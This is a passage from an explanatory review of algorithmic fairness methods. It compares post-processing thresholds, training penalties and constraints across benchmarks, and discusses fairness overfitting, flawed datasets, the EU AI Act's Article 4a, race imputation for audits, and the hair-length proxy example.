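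Nobody can check these conditions from the records alone. If a third of the apparently qualified people in B have positive labels, managers may have rejected the others unfairly, or the measure of qualification may be less reliable in B. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they insist on it anyway. Any alternative requires an assumption about which labels are wrong, and would favour methods that make the same assumption.

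## How well do the methods perform when compared?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, with their own choice of data, base model and settings. These choices matter a great deal. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the accuracy reported by well-known papers on the census income data differs by up to 17 percentage points. Several groups have therefore compared many methods under the same conditions.

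### Results that change with the split

An early comparison, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018), covered four methods: Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover, Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, Calders and Verwer's separate naive Bayes models for each group, and a method that edits each feature until its distribution is the same in every group. The data were census income, German credit, two versions of the COMPAS data, and the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion. Friedler and colleagues randomly split each data set ten times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing.

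No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all the data sets, and a single method's results varied widely from one split to the next. Some of this variation is chance in the test data. The firefighter test sets, a third of the data, contained only 39 people. With two groups of about 20 and acceptance rates near 50%, the gap between the groups' rates has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Chance matters much less in the census test sets, which contained about 10,000 people. The covariance constraint offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women on the census data, but its ratio of acceptance rates still varied a lot, so small changes in the training data must have produced noticeably different classifiers.

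Friedler and colleagues also found that fairness measures largely fall into two clusters, one based on acceptance rates and the other on error rates. They found that the error-rate measures were correlated with overall accuracy, and therefore suggest that fairness and accuracy conflict mostly when fairness is measured by acceptance rates.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied the variation itself. If two models trained on slightly different samples disagree about someone, the decision about that person is close to arbitrary. They built an algorithm that combines many models and abstains when the models disagree too much. Once they took arbitrariness into account, most of the standard benchmarks were close to fair before anyone applied a fairness method. This suggests that some published improvements in fairness are hard to distinguish from noise.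 A bank or court using the algorithm would still have to decide about the people for whom it abstains.

### Unprocessing

Agarwal and colleagues found that their reductions method did at least as well as post-processing, and hundreds of later papers report improvements over post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors distort such comparisons. Researchers usually require post-processing to close the gap between groups completely but allow the competing method a small gap, which is easier to achieve. They also often start from different base models, so a new method may do better only because its scores were more accurate to begin with.

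Suppose an ordinary classifier has an error rate of 18% and a gap of 20 points between groups, while a constrained one has an error rate of 21% and a gap of 4 points, so neither is better on both counts. Cruz and Hardt's solution, unprocessing, keeps the constrained classifier's scores but gives each group a new threshold, chosen only to minimise errors. If the constrained classifier's error rate then falls to 19%, its scores are slightly worse than the ordinary classifier's. The next step is to choose thresholds for the ordinary classifier that reduce its gap to 4 points. If its error rate is then 20%, setting thresholds has worked better than constrained training, which gave an error rate of 21% at the same gap.

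Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and whether someone had moved house. Each task used data on between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. They tested 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method, including ordinary training, with 50 random settings for each. The protected attribute was race, divided into four groups. They measured the parity gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either true or false positive rates. Further tests on two racial groups and on a medical survey brought the total to 11,000 models.

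For each task they took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and varied its thresholds. The resulting classifiers matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of statistical error. Boosted trees produced the best scores on all five tasks, but on three of them the trees were combined with a fairness method, either one that removes correlations between the features and race or the grid version of the reductions method. The results support setting thresholds on the most accurate scores available, however the model was trained.

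Among the methods that intervene before or during training, the reductions method and FairGBM, which adds constraints to boosted trees, offered the best trade-offs. Methods that edit the data lost a lot of accuracy relative to the size of the gap they removed. The two versions of the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, whereas finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available. A developer can also change the thresholds later without retraining.

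Both researchers had a stake in the outcome, since Hardt helped invent the winning post-processing method and Cruz helped invent FairGBM, which it beat. They released their code and the results for every model, so others can check the comparison. Post-processing can also satisfy several fairness measures at once. On the COMPAS and census income data, Jiang and Dobriban used it to satisfy approximate versions of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision, with an accuracy loss close to the smallest possible.

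### When group thresholds are not an option

Setting a threshold for each group requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision, so a lender that may not consider race when it evaluates an applicant cannot set thresholds by race. Training under a penalty or constraint requires the group only for the training data, which Han and colleagues give as one reason to study such methods. For this lender, the useful comparison is between classifiers that do not receive the group. Cruz and Hardt's winning classifiers did receive it, which gave them an advantage. Menon and Williamson's formula could adjust a finished model using an estimate of each person's group, but Cruz and Hardt did not include it in their comparison.

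The result also depends on how close the scores are to exact probabilities. Thresholds are optimal for equalized odds if the scores are exact, and boosted trees trained on a million rows probably produce scores that are nearly so. Cases like Woodworth and colleagues' examples, in which post-processing fails badly, did not arise in any of the data. Cruz and Hardt warn that scores may be further from exact on smaller data sets. The medical survey they used, with about 23,000 people for training, gave similar results but with wide margins of error. They did not test images or text. They measured only equalized odds, so their experiments do not show how thresholds compare with training methods for demographic parity.

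### Penalties and constraints compared

Han and colleagues compared only methods that act during training, in 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets, ten of tables and four of face photographs. The methods were penalties on a smoothed parity gap, the prejudice remover, two adversarial methods and a penalty called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC compares people in pairs and measures whether two people with similar scores are more likely to belong to the same group. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if score and group are independent, so it can detect differences that covariance would not show.

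HSIC had the best overall trade-off, especially on tables, although few researchers had used it as a baseline. It did relatively worse on photographs. A larger penalty weight reliably produced a smaller gap for every method except adversarial debiasing, whose results showed no consistent pattern. Han and colleagues used a simple version that reverses the adversary's gradient and leaves out the middle term in Zhang and colleagues' formula, so the original method may be more stable. During training on tables and photographs, the gap fluctuated much more than accuracy for all the methods. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may therefore get an unusually fair or unfair classifier by chance.

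They also tested three of the penalties on recognising toxic comments, and again found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An early language model, BERT, turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a small network classified the comment from those numbers. The experiment shows that parity penalties can work on text that a language model has processed, but not what happens when one trains the language model itself for parity.

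Kliachkin and colleagues compared hard constraints against penalties and ordinary training. Their first task was to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. They trained small neural networks that did not receive race as an input. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between people recorded as white and those recorded as non-white.

The table shows, in percentage points, the average distance of the two groups' acceptance rates from their mean, which is half the parity gap. The figures are averages over ten runs.

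| Training method | Half-gap, training data | Half-gap, new data | Errors, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 | 9.8 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 9.1 | 9.1 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 8.3 | 5.8 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 7.4 | 8.3 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 8.2 | 8.6 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 9.6 | 10.3 | 21.2% |

The two augmented Lagrangian methods, which adjust multipliers during training much as Cotter and colleagues do, offered the best compromise, though most of the gap remained. The version without smoothing had the smallest gap in acceptance rates on new data. But its gap in how reliable the predictions were for each group, which the constraint did not cover, rose from 5.7 points on the training data to 22.1 on new data.

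The switching method reduces the loss when the constraint is met and reduces the violation when it is not. It kept the groups' losses closest together, but its gap in acceptance rates was no smaller than under ordinary training. Kliachkin and colleagues attribute this to settings that prioritised reducing the loss over meeting the constraint. A more likely explanation is that groups can have equal losses and still have different acceptance rates.

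A second test, on people in Virginia, limited how far the average loss for each of five marital statuses could differ from the average across all five. Training with a penalty satisfied every limit on the training data but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on new data. Overall, it performed about as well as the three constrained methods. The main practical difference was that the penalty weight took extra computation to tune, and results were more sensitive to it than to the constrained methods' settings.

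### Parity that disappears on new data

Parity is particularly hard to achieve with large neural networks because they can classify nearly every training example correctly. The true positive rate is then close to 100% and the false positive rate close to zero in every group, so a penalty on the gaps in these rates has almost no effect. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and the penalty has done little to spread them evenly across groups. A penalty on gaps in acceptance rates has some effect, because the share of positive labels usually differs between groups. But a flexible network can equalise acceptance rates in the training data by learning exceptions for particular examples, and these exceptions do not carry over to new people.

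In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) looked for this failure in chest X-rays and face recognition. They trained a network to detect five conditions in X-rays and measured the difference in AUC between men and women. The table shows the average difference across the five conditions, multiplied by 100. The validation images came from the same collection as the training images, while the test images were labelled separately by radiologists.

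| Training method | Training (about 179,000 images) | Validation (about 45,000) | Test (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Penalty on unequal losses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Penalty for equalized odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Penalty for demographic parity | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data, but their test set is too small to establish this. It has about 105 images of women. If 15 of those show a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a difference of several points between men and women could easily be due to chance. On the validation images, which the network had not trained on in these runs, the difference was about 1 point or less with every method. The X-ray results do show that a gap near zero on the training data is very weak evidence that a penalty has worked,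 because the ordinary network's gap was also near zero.

Cherepanova and colleagues' face recognition results are more convincing. Ordinary networks recognised men more accurately than women, so the researchers changed the training to separate different women's faces by a wider margin. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of people outside the training set, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because women's accuracy fell by 5 points and men's by only 1. The network had learned to tell particular women apart, and this did not carry over to others. A much cruder method worked better. Randomly mislabelling 30% of the men's training photographs reduced the gap on new people from 4.6 points to 3 and slightly raised accuracy for women.

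Cherepanova and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty to held-out data, but fairness on the test data got worse in every case. They think the network overfitted the held-out data instead. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training the network in the ordinary way and then adjusting only its last layer for fairness, which leaves far fewer weights that could overfit. Woodworth and colleagues' final correction on held-out data sets even fewer values, just four probabilities.

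Smaller data sets have the same difficulty. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) measures how much the parity gap differs between training and test data, and tracks this difference on the COMPAS data as the number of training examples changes. How well parity carries over to test data depends on both the data and the training method. Developers should therefore measure the gap on people whose records were not used for training or for choosing the settings, and check that each group is large enough for the measurement to be meaningful.

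### When the population changes

All these tests draw the new people from roughly the same population as the training data, but a deployed classifier may face a different one. Suppose a bank's classifier accepts 90% of qualified applicants with a salary and 50% of qualified applicants who are self-employed, whichever group they belong to. In the training data, three quarters of the qualified people in both A and B have a salary, so the true positive rate is 80% in each group and equal opportunity holds exactly. Then a large employer in B's neighbourhoods closes, and only a quarter of B's qualified applicants now have a salary. B's true positive rate falls to 60%, 20 points below A's, even though the classifier has not changed.

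A random split cannot reveal this risk, because the test data resemble the training data by design. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that the test data also share the training data's biases, whose causes may not recur. It proposes choosing the test data by propensity score matching, which pairs otherwise similar members of different groups. Matching makes the groups more comparable, but it cannot predict how a population will change.

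The medical survey that Cruz and Hardt used provided a mild test of change over time, because the test data came from a later panel of patients than the training data. Group thresholds still matched or beat the other methods, but the panels were at most about a year apart. A bank that uses thresholds can at least recalculate them easily when it notices a new gap between groups, if it has recent outcomes for each group.

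### The data behind the comparisons

Many fairness methods were developed on the same few data sets, which have serious flaws. The German credit data set covers only 1,000 people, its records date from 1973 to 1975, and coding errors make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Friedler and colleagues and several later researchers nevertheless used it to study discrimination by sex. Cruz and Hardt chose not to use German credit or COMPAS, which has biased measurements and features that reveal the label.

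The census income data, usually called Adult, come from a 1994 survey and cover about 49,000 people. Ding and colleagues (2021) built a replacement from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The replacement covers far more people and includes tasks besides predicting income. The income threshold also matters. About 25% of people in Adult earned more than $50,000, compared with 41% in the newer income data that Han and colleagues used, so the high-income label now includes many people with ordinary incomes. Under ordinary training, the gap between men and women was 17 points in the old data and 9 in the new. The two samples differ in other ways too, but a method's success at removing the gap in the 1994 data is a poor guide to how it would perform today.

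Newer data sets are not necessarily suitable. Han and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers ten times on each data set to check whether there was a stable gap to remove.

| Data set (attribute) | People | Gap in acceptance rates (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 45,222 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| COMPAS (race) | 6,172 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| German credit (age) | 1,000 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
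| German credit (sex) | 1,000 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Newer census, income (sex) | 195,665 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| Newer census, employment (sex) | 378,817 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Newer census, moving house (race) | 80,329 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The gaps on the German data vary so much between runs that a method could appear to halve them by luck. The last two data sets have almost no gap in acceptance rates, so any method will look successful on them. Cruz and Hardt, whose five tasks include these two, found the same thing when they compared only black and white people, and advise against using these tasks with two groups. Their main results compare four racial groups, which had much larger gaps. On the income task, for example, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

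### A lender's own applications

Public data sets are only proxies for the decisions that matter, and studies of real applications are rare. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% over twelve months. None of the ordinary models received protected attributes. Alcarva defined the disadvantaged group by a combination of ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The acceptance ratio is that group's acceptance rate divided by the other group's.

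| Model | AUC | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Logistic regression accepted the disadvantaged group at two thirds of the other group's rate, and its true positive rate for that group was 16.5 percentage points lower. The neural network ranked applicants better but widened the disparity. This may be because a more flexible model makes better use of proxies, although the network could also have captured real differences in risk that logistic regression missed.

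Mitigation reduced predictive performance only slightly by these measures. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84, and its AUC was 2.7 points below the neural network's but 3.1 points above logistic regression's. Neither technique requires the applicant's group at the time of the decision. Alcarva concludes that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

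That conclusion rests on one lender and one way of dividing its applicants. AUC also measures how well a model ranks all applicants, while a lender's profit depends mostly on those near its threshold, so a small fall in AUC could cost the lender more or less than expected. Reweighing, which did so well on this lender's data, left most of the gap on the census and COMPAS data that Asiaee and Aryan used. A lender would have to repeat the comparison on its own applications before relying on either method.

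## What if group membership was never recorded?

A parity gap is a comparison between groups, so training under a parity constraint requires the protected attribute even if the finished classifier never receives it. Many organisations don't have this information.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem in American lending. Credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they may not require applicants to state their race and may ask for it only to check compliance. Mortgages are an exception, and public data on mortgage applications include applicants' self-reported race. Health plans may ask new members for their race and ethnicity but cannot get the same information about existing members.

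In the European Union, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies, such as when a law authorises the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can use them more easily.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

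The EU's AI Act now gives this authorisation to almost anyone who builds or uses an AI system. The original Act gave it only to providers (developers) of high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The recitals of the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, justify the extension on the grounds that bias can also arise in these cases, for example in tools that assess applications for public permits.

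The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
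- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and sets no later start date for Article 4a. The main obligations for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so developers can use the data to prepare for them.

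Training under a fairness constraint appears to qualify under Article 4a because it is one way to correct bias, although the article doesn't mention constraints or penalty terms. The article does not require applicants to disclose their ethnicity, and it creates no duty to look for bias outside the development of high-risk systems. The deletion rule may also cause difficulties if the population changes, because a bank that has deleted its group data would have to collect them again to check whether its classifier still satisfies parity.

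### Guessing race from surname and address

An organisation without group data can estimate them, which statisticians call imputation. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It uses census figures on how common each surname is within each racial group and where each group lives, and combines them through Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group) × P(surname | group) × P(place | group).

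The sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every group and then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier postcode example, groups A and B are equal in size, and 80% of A and 20% of B live in postcode 1. Suppose that one in a thousand members of A and six in a thousand members of B have a certain surname. For an applicant with this surname in postcode 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0004 for A and 0.5 × 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.0006 for B, so the chance that the applicant belongs to B is 60%. Given only the surname, the chance would be 86%, and given only the postcode, it would be 20%. For an applicant with the same surname in postcode 2, the chance is 96%.

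The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. If members of B with this surname were instead split evenly between the two postcodes, the correct figure for postcode 1 would be 79%.

American regulators have used this method to look for discrimination in lending. Chen and colleagues report that it supported a $98 million fine against a major car loan company. The case was controversial, partly because the method appeared to exaggerate racial disparities.

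### How guesses distort the gap

Chen and colleagues explain the exaggeration with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and the poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. An auditor who knows only where people live assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poorer one to B. If the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the auditor measures a gap of 100 points, but the true gap is 40. The auditor counted B's 30 successful applicants as members of A, and A's 30 unsuccessful ones as members of B.

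Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. Each person in the richer neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The table compares the two methods under three lending policies, the first two from their paper.

| Approval rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
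| Richer: A 70%, B 80%; poorer: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer: A 80%, B 70%; poorer: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting measures the disparity exactly under the first policy because neighbours get the same treatment whatever their group. It understates the disparity under the third policy, the one that most resembles deliberate discrimination, because the lender favours A over B within each neighbourhood.

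Chen and colleagues then imputed race from location alone for about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which the applicants' race was known. Assigning people to a group overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for assignment from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants who could not be assigned from 6.5% to 63%. They warn against concluding that a low cut-off is better, since its smaller error came from two opposing biases that happened to offset each other.

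A better formula cannot solve the problem in general. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that even with census data, the records are usually compatible with many values of the common disparity measures. Under the third policy above, for example, the auditor sees 77 approvals in the richer neighbourhood and 23 in the poorer one. Depending on who received them, the true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in B's favour to 86 points in A's.

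An auditor of a classifier is in a better position than an auditor of loan officers, because a classifier without randomisation gives the same decision to everyone with the same features. If the auditor accurately estimates the probability of group membership from all of those features, weighting by these probabilities gives the correct gap in acceptance rates. Estimating them requires a separate data set that records both the features and the group.

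### Training on estimated groups

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, ask what an estimate of group membership must get right to be useful in a fairness constraint. They imagine that one organisation with group data builds the estimate, and another without group data uses it to train a classifier.

Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let e be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. The group's error rate is

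average of (z × e) / average of z.

This formula also works when z is a fraction, so a developer can replace z with an estimate such as 0.8. Constraining the estimated rates also constrains the true rates if, for each group, the two match for every classifier that training might choose. If they always differ by at most 2 percentage points, equal estimated rates limit the true gap between groups to 4 points.

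This requires much less than identifying each person's group. For demographic parity, the estimates only have to be right on average, both in the whole population and among the people each possible classifier accepts. If the estimates for 1,000 accepted people add up to 620 members of A, about 620 of those people need to belong to A, but it doesn't matter which ones.

The exact probability of belonging to a group, given the features, always meets this condition for demographic parity, but may not meet it for measures that use the label. In the earlier example where group A repays more often than group B in the same postcode, weighting people by their postcode's group shares gives a 47-point gap in true positive rates, while the actual gap is 41 points.

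Diana and colleagues therefore train the estimate in a game similar to the reductions method. An "Auditor" looks for the classifier whose group error rates the current estimate gets most wrong, and a "Learner" corrects the estimate. They prove that the final estimate is approximately correct for every classifier the developer might choose, if the type of model used for the estimate can achieve this and both players solve their learning problems. The proof also assumes that both organisations' data come from the same population, so an estimate built in one city could fail in another where the groups live in different places.

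They tested linear estimates of race, sex and age on six tasks from census data for New York state, using the reductions method to equalise overall error rates between groups. On the income task, their estimate of age worked almost as well as the real attribute. With the estimate of sex, the smallest gap they could reach was about 0.7 points larger than with the real attribute. Yes-or-no guesses at group membership usually did worse, but an ordinary linear regression that produced fractions often did well without the game.

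On some tasks the estimate failed and the classifier violated its constraint. Diana and colleagues could detect each of these failures while training the estimate, so the organisation with group data can withhold a bad estimate from the organisation without group data, which cannot check it.

### What an accurate guess can hide

In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam calculate the largest true gap consistent with a measured one. They assume that the developer knows how often the group predictor makes each kind of mistake, and that these mistakes are fairly rare.

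Suppose a group predictor assigns 1,000 people to groups A and B and gets 20 wrong, 10 in each direction. Of the 400 qualified people, it assigns 200 to each group, and the classifier accepts 140 of each 200, so the measured true positive rate is 70% in both groups. But suppose all 20 misassigned people are qualified, and the classifier accepted the 10 who really belong to A and refused the 10 who really belong to B. The true rates are then 150/200 = 75% in A and 130/200 = 65% in B. The measured rates can therefore be equal when the true rates differ by 10 points, even if the group predictor is 98% accurate.

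Equalising the measured rates can allow a larger true gap than leaving them slightly unequal. Suppose instead that all 20 mistakes are members of B counted as members of A. If the measured rate is 70% in both groups, the true gap could be as large as 14 points in A's favour or 6 in B's. If the classifier instead accepts 68% of those assigned to A and 72% of those assigned to B, the true gap is at most 10 points in either direction.

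Bharti and colleagues use post-processing to minimise this worst case, and leave a training version to future work. On chest X-rays, their model for predicting a patient's sex was wrong 2.3% of the time. The correction lowered the largest possible gap in true positive rates from about 10 percentage points to 6. The actual gap was smaller when they equalised the measured rates instead, but a developer without group data could not know this.

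Another approach is to allow for errors in the group data during training. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) uses an existing model that matches images with text to estimate how often the recorded groups are wrong, then accounts for that error rate in training. It does not use the model to relabel anyone. The paper reports smaller gaps in AUC than competing methods achieved.

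### Protecting whoever has the highest loss

A developer can also skip estimating groups and instead reduce the loss of the people the model serves worst. If a group makes up at least a fifth of the population, its average loss cannot exceed the average loss of the fifth of people with the highest losses. Reducing that average therefore lowers the upper limit on the average loss of any group that large.

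Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of this idea, called distributionally robust optimisation. For a cut-off η, training minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)².

Only people with a loss above η have any influence, and those far above it have the most. With η = 0.95, someone with a loss of 2.2 counts 25 times as much as someone with a loss of 1.2. The developer chooses a minimum group size, which determines the best η. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the method limits the average loss of every group of at least that size.

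The robust method was meant for services such as speech recognition, where people leave if the system works badly for them. A minority that leaves contributes less data, so the next version works even worse for it. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training was about equally accurate for both at first, but after 500 rounds one group had almost no users left. The robust method kept accuracy at about 80%.

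They also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked online workers to retype tweets in one dialect or the other, then used their answers to simulate how many users would stay. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

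For yes-or-no decisions, the guarantee can fail to limit a group's error rate at all. If a classifier is wrong about 25% of people, it is wrong about everyone in the worst-off fifth, so the guaranteed maximum error rate for a group of that size is 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

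### When the highest losses are bad labels

A person may have a high loss because the model serves them badly or because their label is wrong, and robust optimisation does not distinguish between the two. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to reduce this problem with a second model, the adversary. It uses each person's features and label to distribute extra weight so as to raise the main model's loss, while everyone keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary is a simple linear model, so it can single out people only if they have something in common, and it cannot easily pick out mislabelled people scattered at random through the data.

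The table shows the lowest AUC of any group, followed by the AUC for everyone. None of the models received race or sex, in training or afterwards. The robust method used the cut-off that gave the best overall AUC.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Robust optimisation | Adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.867; 0.898 | 0.869; 0.899 | 0.881; 0.907 |
| Law school | 0.790; 0.813 | 0.683; 0.709 | 0.798; 0.823 |
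| COMPAS | 0.674; 0.748 | 0.616; 0.699 | 0.658; 0.743 |

Adversarial weights helped a little on the first two data sets and lowered both figures on the third, COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to unreliable labels and to features that are weak predictors of race. A linear model predicted race correctly for 61% of people in the COMPAS data and 90% in the census data. But most people in the census data are white, so guessing "white" for everyone would also score well.

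When Lahoti and colleagues changed labels at random in the census data, both methods got worse. They had set the robust method to protect groups of at least 20%, and its performance dropped sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In the earlier example, 60% of both groups were qualified, but the managers turned down two thirds of the qualified people in group B. A model that sees only qualifications gives every qualified person a score of 0.67. The qualified people whom the managers rejected have the highest loss, and they make up 20% of everyone. Minimising the loss of the worst-off fifth lowers every qualified person's score to 0.5, because that fits the unjust rejections better. An adversary would do little to prevent this, since "qualified but rejected" is an easy pattern to find.

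Even with sound labels, neither method aims at parity. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that improving results for the worst-off group does not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups, though some studies found that it also helped with equalized odds. Narrowing the gaps does not necessarily help the worst-off group either. Lahoti and colleagues tested a parity penalty that did use race and sex in training. On the census data, the gap in false positive rates between men and women was 5 points or less, but the lowest group AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.867 under ordinary training.

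Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that without group data, it is hard to tell whether such methods work in a real application. A sample of people whose group and outcome are known would allow a direct check, and it could be much smaller than the training data. American lenders could use the answers applicants volunteer, and European companies could collect a sample under Article 4a. But people who volunteer their race may differ from those who don't, and a small sample may contain too few members of a minority to measure its error rates.

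## Does a constrained classifier still treat people by group, and is that lawful?

A developer can use the protected attribute to measure the parity gap during training and then withhold it from the finished classifier. Menon and Williamson showed that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity that doesn't receive the attribute still depends on an estimate of each person's group, and experiments show that trained models use such estimates. The classifier may therefore still treat people by group, even though the method seems to satisfy American law on both disparate impact, because the gap shrinks, and disparate treatment, because the classifier never receives anyone's group.

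### Hiring by hair length

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. Past employers had considered only work experience. An applicant with 10.2 years had a 50% chance of getting the job, and one more year raised the chance to 92%. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which had played no part in hiring, and women had longer hair on average.

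An ordinary classifier trained on these records used experience alone. Lipton and colleagues trained another under Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, without giving it the applicants' sex as an input. It selected women at 105% of the men's rate, but did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and selected several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

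This happens because a linear classifier with zero covariance must give men and women the same average score. In the simulation, men have 6 more years of experience on average, and women's hair is about 9.7 units longer, so each unit of hair has to count as much as 6/9.7 = 0.62 years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and hair of length 5 then scores 15.1, while a man with 7 years and hair of length 15 scores 16.3. The past employers would have hired about 99% of applicants like her and almost none like him.

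In the earlier postcode example, ordinary training used a proxy because group membership had influenced past decisions. Here the classifier uses hair length only because of the constraint. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives developers an odd incentive to collect more features that reveal the group, even ones unrelated to the job, because those features can improve a constrained classifier's results. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, add that once such a classifier is in use, the incentives it creates may worsen the injustice it was meant to correct.

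Few employers would record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Professors had approved men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the approved women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly (AUC 0.59). The constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other features were more typical of men. Many of the applicants who gained a place were men with features more typical of women.

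The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's rate to 77.6%, the most this method could achieve. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost 100% if accuracy could fall by up to 1%. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets, setting the thresholds to match the constrained classifier's accuracy. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

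| Data set (attribute) | Ordinary | Constrained | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (sex) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (sex) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On two data sets the constraint made the disparity slightly worse, and on the credit data it also lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. Some of this is due to the covariance surrogate, which can be a poor measure of the real gap, so a better training method might come closer to the thresholds. But no training method would remove the problem in the hair-length example, where a classifier that does not receive an applicant's sex can close the gap only by using hair length or by losing most of its accuracy.

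### Networks that learn the group

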